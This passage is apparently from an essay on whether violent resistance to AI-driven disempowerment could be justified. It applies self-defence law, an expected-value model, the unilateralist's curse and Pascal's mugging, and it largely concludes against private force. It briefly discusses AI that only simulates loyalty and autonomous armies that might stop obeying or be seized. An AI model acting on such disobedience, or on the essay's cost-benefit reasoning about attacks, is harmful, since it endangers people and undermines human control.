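Commenters under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disputed both its history and its forecast. One pointed out that pikemen, longbowmen and guns had clearly ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, long before most of Europe became democratic. Another thought the important question is whether the most effective fighters form a class too large to ignore, as the heavy infantry did in Athens. By that reasoning, many people will keep some influence if the decisive weapon is a cheap drone flown by a skilled young engineer, but very few will if it is an AI model that costs billions of dollars.

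A more serious objection is that a government that wins the battle still needs people's cooperation to get much out of a modern economy, and guerrillas can make an occupation extremely expensive. One commenter argued that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. The reply was that a state whose robots can dig the ore and build more robots no longer needs the population's cooperation. Resistance would therefore still work against a government that needs its people or refuses to massacre them, but AI may remove the need, and people would then depend on their rulers' restraint.

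The machines might also be unreliable. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that an AI can only simulate loyalty and honour, and that threats of punishment don't work on it, so even a powerful regime could not fully trust autonomous AI. Insiders or hackers might also take over an automated army. These are real problems for a dictator, but they don't return power to the public, because robots that stop obeying the dictator might obey a rival or no one at all.

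Even if people will soon be unable to revolt, that does not mean they should revolt now. Strikes and votes would lose their force for the same reasons, so the urgency is at least as good a reason to use them now as it is to revolt. Lawful action could also keep revolt possible for longer, for example through a law that limits how far a government may automate its police. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of automation in a way that gives people economic leverage, much as workers now have leverage because they can withhold their labour.

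An early revolt would also have trouble finding recruits. People join revolts when they have a serious grievance, but most would still be comfortable at the start of a gradual loss of control. Later, more people would be willing to join, but they would have less leverage. A small group that attacks early has neither the crowds nor the defecting soldiers that the argument relies on.

### Why a closing window is not enough

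International lawyers have argued for decades about whether a state may attack because it is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a blog post, discusses the version of this test defended by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt. In 2022 Schmitt required that the enemy be able to attack, that it have decided to attack, and that the defender have to act now or lose the opportunity. Being about to lose the last chance to act meets only the third requirement.

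In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, gives states more freedom to use force. He thinks lawyers should ask whether force is necessary rather than whether an attack is imminent, so a state may sometimes strike before an enemy becomes too strong to stop. But he still requires an armed attack, the threat of one, or something equivalent. Alternatives must also have failed or be impracticable, and the state must have competent intelligence that it needs to use force now.

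Gradual disempowerment would not meet these conditions. Companies that adopt AI have not decided to attack anyone, courts and elections still work, and nobody knows when it will be too late to act.

Opinio Juris rejects the test because it invites honest mistakes and gives aggressors a pretext. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, Schmitt relaxed his requirement by counting a state as able to attack if it was likely to acquire the weapon in the near term. According to the post, this leaves unclear whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely acquisition must be. The same questions arise with AI, since someone who expects the window to close in 2027 and someone who expects it to close in 2040 could both claim that it is almost too late.

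*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) makes a good case for dropping the law's requirement that an attack be imminent. It argues that victims should not have to wait until then if force really is the only way to escape the attack. But this argument assumes that force is necessary, and having less and less time to act does not establish that. The imminence rule also limits private force to moments when the authorities cannot help in time, and a process that takes years gives them time to help.

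The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on war accepts that force could in principle be a last resort long before an enemy attacks. It warns that in practice people almost always overestimate the chance that force will succeed and overlook its unintended consequences. A shrinking opportunity to act can change the chance of success, but people still have to compare force with less harmful methods.

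People can also be responsible for their own lack of alternatives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on self-defence, a man who could stop a would-be killer with a Taser destroys it, leaving himself only a gun. It seems he cannot then claim that shooting was necessary, and the same may be true if he expected the attack and deliberately left the Taser at home. A movement that refused to campaign or vote while those methods worked would be in a similar position if it later turned to force. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks such choices count against a defender only when the person posing the threat is not culpable, and most people who help AI to spread are probably not culpable. Even then, he thinks these choices make force harder to justify, but not always wrong. The objection would not apply to children born after campaigning and voting had stopped working,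 because they never had those alternatives.

### A threshold for force

A simple model shows how good the odds would have to be before force did more good than accepting a gradual loss of control. Let *G* be the gain over acceptance if force succeeds, *L* the loss if it fails, and *H* the harm it does either way, such as deaths in the fighting. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected value of force is:

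*pG − (1 − p)L − H*

This is positive only if:

*p > (L + H) / (G + L)*

Suppose *G* is 100, *L* is 60 and *H* is 10. The threshold is 70/160, or about 44%. If people who accepted the loss would have a 70% chance of peacefully regaining everything they had lost, a successful revolt would gain only 30 on average, and the threshold would rise to 70/90, or about 78%. If *H* is as large as *G*, no chance of success is high enough.

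The numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can measure these quantities, but the model's result depends heavily on whether people could reverse a gradual loss of control. If a revolt had the 26% chance of success that Chenoweth and Stephan found for past violent campaigns, *G* would have to be more than about 209 to justify it, roughly twice the value in the first example. A revolt against AI might be more or less likely to succeed than those campaigns.

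The same model shows the flaw in the "now or never" argument for force. Suppose *G* is 100 again, and force has a 30% chance of success today but only 5% in ten years. Its expected value is −22 today and −62 in ten years. Using force now is much better than using it later, but never using it is better than either, with a value of 0.

Force can also be better than acceptance and still be the wrong choice, because the model compares only those two options. If force had a 50% chance of success, its expected value would be +10. If a lawful campaign had only a 30% chance of achieving the same gain, but lost 5 if it failed and did 1 unit of harm whether or not it succeeded, its expected value would be +25.5.

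The model ignores rights too, since it treats an engineer's death as a cost that enough benefit to other people can cancel.

It also does not address who may decide to use force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starting a war without the people's authorisation is an additional wrong, because it acts in their name and exposes them to danger. A government may not fight for its citizens' political interests without their authorisation, since doing so would violate the self-determination it was supposed to protect. This objection applies even more strongly to a private group.

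### When many people decide separately

Anyone can get a calculation like this wrong, and a single person who does can carry out an attack. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the action's value differently, and the one with the most favourable estimate acts. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

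Suppose that force would in fact do more harm than good, and that each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it justified and acting on that judgement. The chance that at least one of them acts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if none of them is selfish or unusually careless. With 100 people, it is over 99%. To keep the risk for a group of 20 down to 5%, each person's chance of error would have to be about 0.26%.

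Real people's errors are correlated, since those who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always made identical errors, the chance of an attack would be only 5%, but their agreement would be no evidence that they were right.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but Austin was the one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

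One remedy is to demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one of the paper's models, when four people could each take the same step, each should do so only if their own estimate of its value is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Another is to defer to the law or a majority vote, even if one still disagrees with the result. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility that everyone affected should have a vote, not just those able to act. For an attack in humanity's name, nearly everyone on Earth would then have a vote.

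A mass revolt is less vulnerable to this problem than a lone attack. If 11 of the 20 people had to agree before anyone acted, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least 11 of them would be wrong would be less than one in a billion.

The obvious objection is that people who defied the majority have often done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop others from acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* adds that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. People who know they might be the most optimistic member of a group can allow for that.

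Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle could do harm where society discourages independent action too strongly. Law and custom already strongly discourage private killing, so the unilateralist's curse may be a better argument for keeping that taboo than for strengthening it. The case for defying the majority is also much weaker for killing than for leaking a document, because killing is irreversible, while other people can answer a document or publish a correction.

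AI developers face the same curse. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a superintelligence safe enough to build, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be about 67%. That is a strong reason for a law that binds them all. National laws leave the same problem between countries, because the most optimistic country can still allow what the others forbid. An international agreement would solve this, but if every country had to consent, the one most sceptical of the agreement could block it.

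### Extreme stakes and tiny probabilities

The chance of success needed to justify force falls as the stakes rise. If *G* is a million while *L* and *H* stay at 60 and 10, a chance of about 0.007% is enough. Anyone who counts all the people who might live in the future can make *G* as large as they like, and under the model, almost any chance of success then justifies violence.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for always following expected value, even when it depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little the owner believes the promise, the stranger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong, but there is no agreement about where. Ignoring every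 small probability would also be a mistake, since it is sensible to wear a seat belt on a short drive even though a crash is unlikely.

A Pascal's mugging relies on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. Fear of extinction from AI doesn't fit that description for people who put the risk at 10% or more, but the chance that a particular attack would prevent extinction is tiny.

Higher stakes do not always strengthen the case for force, because a failed attack could make extinction more likely, in which case *L* grows along with *G*. If failure does a tenth as much damage as success does good, the threshold cannot fall below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, however large the stakes are.

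High stakes also make every other way of reducing the risk more valuable. Suppose survival is worth a trillion lives, counting future people. An attack that improves the odds by one in a billion would be worth a thousand lives, but a campaign that improves them by one in a million would be worth a million. Higher stakes raise both figures but don't change which is larger.

Just war theory makes an exception for extreme stakes. In what Michael Walzer called a supreme emergency, an army may intentionally kill civilians to avert an imminent catastrophe on the scale of a Nazi victory in Europe. Human extinction would be worse, but the exception applies only if the killing is necessary to avert the catastrophe.

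### Ranking the outcomes

How much risk is worth taking also depends on how people rank the possible outcomes. In his 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky urged governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. That ranking makes sense if a nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild, but it does not imply that anyone should risk nuclear war to prevent a loss of self-rule that would leave people comfortable.

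Many people would rather live comfortably without power than die, and this is reasonable. But people who think some lives are worse than death might prefer extinction to permanent rule by a sadistic dictator.

Decision theorists can measure how strongly someone prefers self-rule to a comfortable, powerless future by asking what chance of success would justify a revolt that would either secure lasting self-rule or kill everyone. If extinction has a value of 0 and lasting self-rule a value of 100, someone who answers 80% values the comfortable, powerless future at 80. Someone who would rather die than live under AI would take the gamble at any odds, but a revolt would also risk the lives of everyone who would not.

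The gamble assumes that people who accept a loss of control will stay comfortable. If acceptance had a 25% chance of ending in extinction, its expected value for the person who answered 80% would fall from 80 to 60, the same as a revolt with a 60% chance of success. People who think gradual disempowerment is likely to end in death therefore have more reason to take risks to prevent it. They also have more reason to support a ban, which would not require gambling on a revolt.

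A lasting ban is hard to rank because it would also delay any cures that superintelligence might bring. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* argues that superintelligence would kill the same people it was supposed to cure. Medical research could continue without it, with help from more specialised AI.

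Whether that answer succeeds depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die every year. If a safe superintelligence would save half of them, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Each year of delay would therefore prevent more deaths among people now living than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Safety research might reduce the risk that quickly for a few years, but a permanent ban would continue to cause deaths after the risk had stopped falling. Some people who fear extinction therefore want a ban that ends once somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely.
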